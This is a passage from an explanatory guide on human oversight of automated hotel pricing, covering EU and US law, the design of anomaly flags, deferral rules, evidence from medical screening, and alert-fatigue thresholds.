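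A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person has to approve it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores help banks decide whether to lend. The bank makes the final decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The score therefore still counts as an automated decision when a loan officer approves each loan but nearly always follows the score.

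An ordinary room price is not a decision about an individual, since everyone who searches for that room and date sees the same offer. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, distinguish this dynamic pricing, which follows supply and demand, from personalised pricing, which depends on who the customer is. Personalised prices come closer to falling under Article 22 because they use data about a particular guest, but paying €20 more for a room probably isn't a "similarly significant" effect. Other rules may apply, such as the New York law Marty and Warin cite, which requires online sellers to disclose personalised prices.

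Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance, but not those used to price hotel rooms. A hotel chain's recruitment software is therefore more likely to fall under Article 14 than its revenue management system.

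Lawmakers have also postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 move the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Competition law and the freedom to reject a price

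For pricing software, the more relevant cases concern competition. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents to American landlords. The government alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents and designed its software to align their prices.

The settlement allows automatic acceptance of recommendations, but each landlord must be able to set the terms individually. RealPage may not stop a landlord from rejecting or overriding a recommendation, and it may not require or reward acceptance.

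According to the government's complaint, RealPage's software never recommended a rent below a floor based on competitors' figures, but it could recommend one above the matching ceiling. The settlement also requires RealPage to let recommendations pass both limits by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses. With a floor of $1,500 and a ceiling of $2,000, a landlord who allows rents 5% above the ceiling, up to $2,100, must also allow them 5% below the floor, down to $1,425.

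These negotiated terms bind RealPage and are not a court's ruling on what all pricing software must do. In May 2026, Learn Laws' *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had answered eight public comments and intended to seek the court's approval. RealPage agreed to follow the terms in the meantime.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests sued several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip for using Cendyn's pricing software, GuestRev, which they argued had inflated room rates. The opinion, published on FindLaw, describes an "autopilot" setting that sends GuestRev's prices straight to the hotel's own system. Hotel staff need "override permissions" to depart from a recommended price, but the software doesn't require a hotel to follow its recommendations. The guests pointed to Cendyn's marketing claim that users accept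 90% of its recommendations.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with another, and they had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. The court reasoned that hotels can get information from the same source and still compete, as they could if many hired the same market research firm. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) notes that the licences left the hotels free to price rooms "in accordance with their own judgment". The court also said that an agreement among competing hotels to follow the recommendations would undoubtedly be illegal. Law360 reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

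Other courts have reached similar results. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic Collusion Theories Check Out Time* (2025) describes two dismissed suits, one over Cendyn's software in Atlantic City and the other over national chains' use of IDeaS.

RealPage's settlement and the Cendyn ruling both give weight to whether each business remains free to reject the software's prices, and neither requires a person to read each price. A hotel can therefore accept prices automatically, but it should choose its own limits and record why it chose them. It should also be careful about rules an outside company imposes. Marty and Warin describe the Eturas case, in which a shared booking system capped travel agencies' discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the cap and didn't object could be part of an illegal arrangement.

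This could matter for franchise chains. Headquarters can tell the managers of hotels it owns to accept every recommendation, but franchised hotels belong to separate owners, some of whom may compete with one another. Neither American case settles how hard a chain may press those owners to follow the same software.

### Why required approval can fail

Ben Green (2022) argues against relying on human approval in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and found that most people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. They often miss the algorithm's mistakes, and they may override it when it is right. He also objects that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. The agency and the vendor can cite the person who signs off as a safeguard, and that person takes the blame when something goes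 wrong. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

Green wrote about governments, whose algorithms can affect a person's liberty or income. A bad room price does much less harm, and a hotel can usually find out whether it lost money. But his first objection, in effect that r is low, applies directly to the approval rule. If the resort's reviewer catches only 10% of mistakes, approval saves €120 on average and costs €150. The resort would then do better to drop approval for summer prices, although finding out why the reviewer catches so few mistakes would be a better remedy.

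The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's concerns but explains what might make oversight work. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four necessary conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The person must have a means to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the task. The EDPS adds that the organisation must allow enough time for review.

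Polish job centres lacked several of these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, staff had the power to stop wrong debt notices. Many sent notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

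For the resort, these conditions mean that the analyst needs to see the forecast and the bookings so far, and must be able to stop all 552 prices at once. The chain should set aside two hours for the work and let the analyst refuse the prices without a superior's permission. It should not judge the analyst by how many proposals they approve. The EDPS's examples are mostly failures, so they are better evidence of what undermines oversight than of what makes it succeed.

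The EDPS also warns that human oversight can't make up for a defective system and may legitimise it. A chain should take this warning seriously even when approval saves more than it costs. At the resort, with an error rate of 2%, each summer repricing carries an expected loss of €1,200, and approval reduces the total cost by €810. Improving the software to a 0.5% error rate would save €900 each time, not counting the cost of the improvement. Approval would still be worthwhile then, because it would save another €240 and cost €150.

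## Write the flags that mark an exception

A price flag measures something that people treat as a sign of trouble, such as how far the price moved or how much money depends on it. Software can't test directly whether a price is wrong, because if it could calculate the right price, it would have charged that price.

A flag for unusual prices can send an analyst a correct price and miss a wrong one. Suppose a hotel has 40 double rooms left for a Saturday in October at €180 each, and a band announces a concert nearby, which makes €260 the right price. If the software raises the price to €260, the flag sends it to an analyst because it is unusual. If the software has no data on the concert and leaves the price at €180, the flag misses the error because that price is ordinary, and selling all 40 rooms at it costs the hotel €3,200.

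### Fixed rules

A fixed rule might flag any change above 10%, any price of zero, or any double room that costs more than a suite in the same hotel. These rules need little computing power and are easy to explain. They work best on prices that could never be right, but they miss every mistake that stays within the limits.

A rule can also flag cases where something should have changed but didn't. For example, if bookings for a date triple in a day and the price stays the same, an analyst should check the price.

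Developers can write the same kind of rule for AI agents. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes listing an agent's permitted actions in a separate specification, with checkpoints for prior approval. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so the limits don't depend on the agent restraining itself.

### Distance from past prices

A 10% limit treats a hotel with steady prices the same as one whose prices swing every week. A flag can instead measure how far a price is from what the hotel usually charges. The residual is the price minus the expected price, and the standardised residual divides this by the normal amount of variation:

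z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the price, m is the mean of comparable past prices and s is their standard deviation. A common choice is to flag a price when z is above 3 or below −3.

Suppose the hotel's prices on nine comparable Saturdays were €170, €174, €176, €178, €180, €182, €184, €186 and €290, the last during an earlier concert. Their mean is €191 and their standard deviation is €37. The €290 price raises both so much that the new concert price of €260 has a z of only 1.8 and triggers no flag.

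A robust version of the formula limits the influence of such extreme values:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the past prices from their median. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as the ordinary version when prices follow a bell curve. In the example, the median is €180 and the MAD is €4, so €260 has a z of 13.5 and triggers the flag. If more than half of the past prices are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the system needs a minimum MAD.

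Both versions compare the concert night with mostly ordinary Saturdays, so neither flags the unchanged €180, which scores −0.3 on the first and 0 on the second. Suppose the hotel also had records of a dozen concert nights, with a mean price of €255 and a standard deviation of €15. Compared with those nights, €260 scores 0.3 and €180 scores −5. The system would then flag €180 as an exception and pass €260, the right price, but only if it had a record of the new concert.

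### Shewhart's control charts

The limit of three standard deviations comes from factories. Walter Shewhart, a physicist, devised the control chart in 1924 at Western Electric, an American maker of telephone equipment. The chart plots measurements from a production line over time, with limits three standard deviations on either side of the mean. Shewhart distinguished chance causes, which are the many small influences that make every batch slightly different, from assignable causes, which someone can find and fix, such as a worn tool. A point outside the limits was a reason to look for an assignable cause.

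If the measurements follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits even when nothing has changed. At the example chain's 156,000 price changes a day, that would produce about 420 false alarms daily.

Control limits describe what a process normally does, while a specification describes what the product should be. A drill that makes every hole a millimetre too wide stays within its control limits, even though every part it produces is scrap. The unchanged concert price passes for the same reason.

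Shewhart's method also assumes a stable process, but room prices are supposed to rise in summer and on busy weekends. The expected price therefore has to allow for the season, the day of the week and the time left before arrival, or the chart will flag most August prices.

### Flags that look beyond the price

A flag for unfamiliar inputs checks whether the data behind a price resemble the data used to build the model. The simplest version flags any input outside its past range. A better one also checks combinations, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance, D. For two inputs that lie a and b standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of ρ,

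D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a hotel's bookings and its competitors' prices usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above normal, their Mahalanobis distance from normal, D, is 2.1. If bookings are two standard deviations above normal and competitors' prices are two below, D is 6.3, although neither number is unusual alone. The feed of competitors' prices may have broken. A flag based on D misses bad data that look normal, such as a feed that keeps repeating last week's plausible prices.

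For the concert night, a jump in bookings would trigger the flag. If the hotel usually gets two bookings a day for that date and then gets 14, the flag would alert an analyst, whatever the price. By then, the hotel would have sold 14 rooms for €80 less than it could have.

Disagreement between two models is useful when they can fail in different ways. The flag compares the gap between their prices with the usual gap. If the first model proposes €180 for the concert night, a second model that uses event listings might propose €250, which would show that €180 may be too low, but one that uses the same bookings as the first will probably also propose €180.

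A flag for large consequences is based only on the money at stake, not on the chance of error. One version multiplies the price change by the expected bookings. It misses the unchanged concert price because the result is zero. Another version multiplies the price by the number of unsold rooms. It catches the concert price but also flags every other busy Saturday. Both versions miss small mistakes, even when there are thousands of them.

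Complaints and staff reports can also serve as flags. A receptionist who hears about the concert can report it before anyone books. Guests are a less balanced source, since they complain about high prices but not about bargains.

People harmed by a decision may also stay silent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and that 10% should have had a smaller award. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so a flag triggered only by objections would miss most of these errors.

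| Flag | Price raised to €260 (right) | Price left at €180 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Change above 10% | Flag, as the change is 44% | No flag |
| Standardised residual above 3 | No flag, at 1.8 | No flag, at −0.3 |
| Robust residual above 3 | Flag, at 13.5 | No flag, at 0 |
| Unusual number of bookings | Flag once fans start booking | Flag once fans start booking |
| Gap of over €30 from a second model that reads event listings | No flag, as the gap is €10 | Flag, as the gap is €70 |
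| Unsold rooms worth over €5,000 | Flag, at €10,400 | Flag, at €7,200 |
| Uncertain demand forecast | Probably a flag, as concerts are rare | No flag, as ordinary Saturdays are easy to forecast |
| Complaint or staff report | Perhaps, if a guest objects | Only if staff report the concert |

### Chow's rule for uncertain cases

Many models give a confidence score with each answer, and a flag can send the least certain answers to a person. C. K. Chow worked out when this pays in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a referral costs c. If the model's chance of being right is p, acting on its answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. The machine should therefore refer the case when

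p ≤ 1 − c

With c at 0.2, the classifier refers any case at or below 80% confidence to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact score above that threshold doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

Chow's rule is a special case of the approval rule p × r × L > c + d, where p is the chance of a mistake. It assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, and it includes the cost of delay in c.

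A room price can be slightly or badly wrong, so its flag should use the general form of the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), which refers a case when its expected loss is at least the review cost, c. Suppose the loss is one cent per squared euro of pricing error. If the software's errors average zero with a standard deviation of €10, the expected loss is €1. At €20, it is €4. If a review costs €2.50, an analyst should see prices whose errors have a standard deviation above about €16.

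Researchers call the wider approach selective prediction, because the model answers only some cases. They judge it by how many cases the model keeps and how often it is wrong on those. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tests it on software that labels each pixel in an image. One method with a single uncertainty threshold referred 33.4% of pixels for review and cut error by 26.5%. Another, with an adaptive threshold, referred 25.0% and cut error by 79.5%. The single threshold wasted review on pixels that were uncertain but correct. The methods also measured uncertainty differently, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference.

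### Learning to defer

Chow's rule considers only how likely the model is to be wrong. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also considers whether the person would do better. The ideal rule refers a case when

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the model is right

Suppose the software is 70% likely to be right about each of two prices. An analyst is 90% likely to be right about the first, because they know the local events, but only 60% likely to be right about the second, which is for a hotel in an unfamiliar city. Chow's rule with c at 0.2 refers both prices to the analyst, while learning to defer refers only the first, where the analyst is more likely than the software to be right.

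Mozannar and Sontag found a sound way to train such a system in 2020. The model can output "defer" instead of one of its normal answers. Training always rewards the correct answer, but rewards "defer" only on cases where the human expert was right, so the model learns which cases the expert tends to get right.

An expert's accuracy can change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They built a system that tracks such changes and compared it with ordinary learning to defer on naming objects in pictures. When they replayed the real answers of three people, 200 answers each, the system raised overall accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The smallest gain could be due to chance. The other experts were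 simulated, and no working team has tried the system.

Hotels would struggle to train any of these systems well, because training requires cases with known right answers and a record of what the analyst would have done. A hotel knows how many rooms it sold at €180, but it never learns how many it would have sold at €260 on the same night.

### Referring cases when reviewers are busy

A referral costs more when other cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this in the rule. Their system refers a case when the model's chance of being right is below

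1 − M / E

where E is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more referral, including the delay it causes to other cases. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs 0.25, the system refers anything below 75% when reviewers are free. If a long queue adds 0.20 to the cost, the limit falls to 55%, and the model keeps more of its doubtful answers.

The system also has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence. It gets feedback only on the cases it refers, because nobody checks the rest. If a few lucky results make one level look safe, the system stops referring cases at that level and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The researchers' algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until it has enough reviews.

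In simulations, allowing for the queue greatly reduced costs when reviewers were slow. But the simulated reviewers never made mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how much a tired or hurried team would gain.

### Flags in front of real reviewers

Breast cancer screening provides much better evidence, because radiologists read many images, most of them normal, and doctors can later confirm many of the results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. It raised alerts for the most suspicious ones only if the radiologist had already judged them unsuspicious.

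Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. Accepting it led to 204 diagnoses of cancers they had initially missed, or about one for every eleven alerts.

The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, even though the researchers adjusted for who read each examination and for the AI's prediction. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the system.

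The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where the AI made the same judgement but nobody saw it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The cancer counts are small and the groups may have differed, but one would expect this gap if people read less carefully after a reassuring tag.

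*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or a comparison group. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read images with an AI risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, two readers examined every image.

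The trial counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and so include cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial tested whether AI did no worse, so the lower rate doesn't prove it did better. An earlier analysis of 80,033 of the women, cited in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found 44.3% less reading work with AI. Low-risk images still had one human reader, so the trial supports using flags to divide reviewers' time but doesn't test leaving unflagged cases to the software.

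Worledge and colleagues tested flags on a task closer to office work. They gave 66 law students 12 debt cases each and ten minutes for each case. About half the students saw recommendations from an AI tool that checked seven legal requirements, flagged those without enough evidence and quoted the relevant passages. On the average requirement, these students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. When they judged that the evidence did not support the claimed debt, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 30% for students working alone, though only 14 of the 204 reviews involved a real defect.

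The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The quotations may have helped them check the AI's work, as the researchers intended, but the experiment can't confirm this because no group saw flags without quotations.

### Why a confident model can be wrong

Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that his rule does poorly when a model's estimates of those probabilities are far off. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A chain can check this by grouping past forecasts by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with how often its forecasts were right. For demand forecasts, it can count how often actual bookings fell inside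 the range that should contain them 90% of the time.

Saketos and colleagues tested a plausible confidence score that failed badly on medical exam questions. They had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and another 68%. A referral system that treated the score as the probability of a correct answer incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best system that learned from reviews. On mathematics questions, the scores were more informative, and treating them as probabilities often worked well. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose unstable answers but not a mistake it makes every time.

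Outputs with low confidence can still be correct. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), human experts checked the 40 least confident outputs of a model that extracts data from clinical trial plans, and agreed with 35 of them. They agreed with all 24 outputs in a random sample of the rest. Errors may be more common among the low-confidence outputs, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

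On the concert night, a pricing model might forecast demand for 36 to 44 rooms at €180, a narrow range because ordinary Saturdays vary little. The range reflects only the data the model has, so a concert missing from that data doesn't widen it. Average calibration can hide this problem. A model whose 90% range holds on 329 of 365 nights looks well calibrated, even if the range fails on all ten concert nights. The chain should check calibration separately for events, new hotels and other cases where mistakes are costly.

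### When a flag goes out of date

A flag can stop working even if nobody changes it. Suppose a hotel chain flags every price change above €20. That is a 17% change when its average room costs €120, but only 10% when the average reaches €200. The analysts then get more flags without any increase in mistakes.

Flags based on recent history have the opposite problem, because they can come to treat a fault as normal. If a broken feed makes the Saturday price 15% too low, the robust flag will catch it at first. Once five of the nine Saturday prices in the history are wrong, the median is a wrong price too. Further wrong prices then pass, and the first correct one may trigger the flag.

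A new version of the pricing model can also change what a confidence score means. A 70% cut-off that referred the worst 3% of prices under the old version might refer almost none under the new one. Ordinary technical monitoring may not reveal this. In a review of 44 studies, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note that a model's performance can decline as data change while processor and memory use stay normal.

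The chain should therefore record why each flag exists, who maintains it and which model version it was written for. It can also keep a file of past cases, including the concert, the broken feed and the €300 suite listed at €30. After every change to the model or the flags, it can run these cases through the flags again. If the suite no longer triggers a flag, someone should fix the flag before the new version starts setting prices. The chain should also run this test when the number of flags raised suddenly falls, because the flags may have stopped working.

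## Set thresholds and order the queue

Once a chain has flags that work, it must decide how sensitive to make them and which flagged prices analysts should review first. Recall is the share of wrong decisions that the flags catch, and precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong. Making a flag more sensitive usually raises recall and lowers precision.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the example chain's software is more accurate than in the earlier examples and gets only 156 of its 156,000 daily price changes wrong (0.1%). A flag with 90% recall catches about 140 of them. If it also marks 2% of the correct changes, or about 3,120, its precision is only 4.3%. Each of the 25 analysts then gets about 130 flagged prices a day, of which five or six are wrong.

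The general formula is

precision = R × b / (R × b + f × (1 − b))

where R is recall, b is the base rate (the share of all decisions that are wrong) and f is the share of correct decisions that the flag marks. The base rate has a large effect. If 1% of the changes were wrong, the same flag would have a precision of 31%. A chain that improves its pricing software should therefore expect precision to fall, even though the flag works as well as before.

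People easily overlook that even an accurate test can give many false positives when the condition is rare. INFORMS (2025) warns banks about this with a medical example. If 1% of people have a disease and a test is 99% accurate, about half of its positive results are false.

The best way to raise the flag's precision is to mark fewer correct price changes. Halving the share of correct changes it marks would raise precision from 4.3% to 8.3%, while catching every error would raise it only to 4.8%. For precision to reach 50%, the flag could mark only about one in 1,100 correct changes.

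A more sensitive flag can reduce the number of mistakes that analysts see. If it marks 5% of correct changes, it produces about 7,800 false flags a day, far more than the 4,500 reviews the team can do. Even if it caught all 156 wrong prices, analysts who took the flags in random order would reach only 88 of them. The 2% version produces about 3,260 flags in total, so analysts can review them all and see all 140 mistakes it catches.

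The earlier figure of 420 false alarms a day from a three-standard-deviation limit assumes that changes follow a bell curve. The number rises quickly if large changes are more common than under a bell curve. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, 1.4% of changes fall outside the limit, or about 2,160 a day.

Banks that monitor payments for money laundering work with similar precision. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. The survey doesn't measure precision exactly, because a report is only a suspicion and the institute represents banks and wants the rules changed. But Columbia SIPA's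 *Detecting Financial Crimes* similarly estimates that false positives average 90–95%.

### Rank flags by what a minute of review is worth

Computer security teams also get more alerts than they can read. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes replacing yes-or-no alerts with risk scores, so that analysts can start at the top of a ranked list. The score can depend on other alerts. For example, it can rise when the same computer has just triggered several. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of such systems, defines the goal as covering as much expected threat as possible in the time analysts have, and reports that ranking by severity alone is inadequate.

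For prices, the equivalent is to rank flags by the expected loss that each minute of review prevents:

p × r × L / t

The top line is the expected benefit from the approval rule, and t is the review time in minutes. The table assumes that the analyst catches every mistake.

| Flag | Chance of a mistake | Loss avoided | Review time | Expected loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2% | €5,000 | 4 minutes | €25 |
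| A | 30% | €50 | 1 minute | €15 |
| C | 60% | €20 | 1 minute | €12 |

The analyst should review B first, then A, then C, even though C is the price most likely to be wrong. A manager who judges the queue by its precision will want to put C first, because 49 of every 50 flags like B turn out to be false.

The order depends on rough estimates. If the analyst catches only half of the mistakes in cases like B, the value of reviewing B drops to €12.50 a minute and A moves ahead. A should also go first if it is for tonight and B is for next August, because most of B's €5,000 can still be avoided tomorrow. An analyst with three minutes left in the day should review A and C, because there isn't time to finish B.

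Labels such as "high priority" are a poor substitute for these estimates because people overuse them. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance for chemical plants and similar sites, suggests that about 5% of alarms should be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. In a student thesis on one company's alarm data, Hills found five to six times the standard share of high-priority alarms.

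### Group flags that have one cause

One wrong forecast for a Saturday can trigger flags on all six of a hotel's room types. If these arrive as six separate cases, an analyst checks the same forecast six times, or several analysts check it and reach different conclusions. The queue should show the flags as one case, with the forecast at the top.

Honeywell's *Synopsis*, which describes an alarm review at the Sizewell nuclear power station, calls this principle "one cause, one alarm". Applying it to four redundant sets of reactor protection equipment made it possible to reduce the number of alarms from 696 to 233.

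Grouping flags also changes their ranking. Suppose a feed of competitors' prices fails and triggers 1,200 flags, each with an expected loss of €10 and a review time of two minutes. Reviewing them separately is worth €5 a minute, which ranks them below A, B and C. Their total expected loss is €12,000, so if an analyst can find the broken feed in ten minutes, reviewing them as a group is worth €1,200 a minute.

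A group can also hide an unrelated mistake. If one of the 1,200 prices is €30 for a suite that should be €300, repairing the feed won't correct it. After the repair, the system should recalculate every price in the group and flag any that still look wrong.

### Suppress repeats carefully

A price that moves back and forth between 9% and 11% above its last approved level will repeatedly trigger a flag set at 10%. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity and one went off 921 times in a week.

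Engineers prevent such repeats with a deadband. In the hotel example, the flag could turn on at 10% and not turn on again until the price had dropped to within 8% of its approved level. Plant operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

Suppressing repeat alerts can hide suspicious activity. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, describes a U.S. Bank rule that blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days. The rule applied however suspicious the new activity was, and even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three of the bank's monitoring rules in 2013 found that the suppression rule had blocked about 6,888 alerts that deserved investigation.

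A hotel chain should suppress a flag only while the facts stay roughly the same. If an analyst accepts a 12% increase at noon and the software proposes a 40% increase at three o'clock, the analyst needs to see a new flag.

### When people ignore alerts

Hospitals have studied ignored alerts for decades. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and a doctor who prescribes the drug anyway overrides the alert. An analyst at a hotel chain does the equivalent by looking at a flagged price and leaving it unchanged.

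Override rates for medication alerts are very high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint covering 44 studies, puts the pooled rate for drug interaction alerts at 79.8%; individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95%. Inpatient prescribing there triggered more than three alerts per drug ordered.

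A high rate of dismissed alerts doesn't prove that people are careless. At the example chain, where precision is 4.3%, an analyst who judged every flag correctly would still leave 95.7% of flagged prices unchanged. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to check which alerts deserved a response.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* did this by reviewing patients' records. Only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically appropriate, so most overrides were responses to bad alerts. Doctors responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts, but almost two-thirds of those mistakes involved appropriate alerts, which implies that doctors mishandled roughly half of the appropriate alerts. The researchers suggest that so many irrelevant alerts had made overriding a habit.

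Comparing override rates across types of alert can help separate the two problems. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that similarly high rates for every type suggest fatigue. If doctors wrongly override mainly one type, they may be misjudging its importance, or it may be poorly designed. Making the danger clearer in that alert could then help more than reducing the number of alerts.

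Differences between reviewers need the same care. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts, with little change between 2020 and 2024. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. The higher rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Across all specialties, doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had used such painkillers before and about 4% when the patient had not. Many were probably relying on the patient's history, though that doesn't prove they were right. An analyst who dismisses most flags at one hotel may likewise have information about it that the software lacks.

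Ray and colleagues found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and that review simply counted alerts. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall, from an established baseline, in the share of alerts that people handle appropriately. Nobody has validated this measure, but it is more informative than a rising override rate. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, the override rate for drug allergy alerts at two academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Either fatigue or less accurate alerts could explain that rise.

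Even alerts that people act on may do little good. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. A hotel chain should likewise check whether its flags prevent losses, as well as count how many prices analysts change.

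### Alarm limits in control rooms

Process industries such as oil refining set numerical limits on how many alarms one operator should face. The main references are EEMUA 191, an industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's summary gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and at most ten in any ten-minute period. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which should occur less than 1% of the time. The summary uses the third edition of EEMUA 191, and EEMUA published a fourth, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

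The average allows an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the result. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them, so they are a reasonable starting point but not experimental findings.

With 3,260 flags a day, each analyst at the example chain gets nearly four every ten minutes. This may be manageable, because analysts have six hours set aside for review, while a plant operator also has to run the plant. But when the chain times its reviews, it should include the time spent on corrections, because the team can handle only 900 flags a day if each takes ten minutes.

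Averages also hide the worst days. HPOG's briefing cites the Longford gas plant in Australia, where operators usually faced 300 to 400 alarms a day but had 8,500 during one incident. It warns that operators who get as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion. A hotel chain should therefore test its thresholds on records from a day with a major storm or a mass cancellation.

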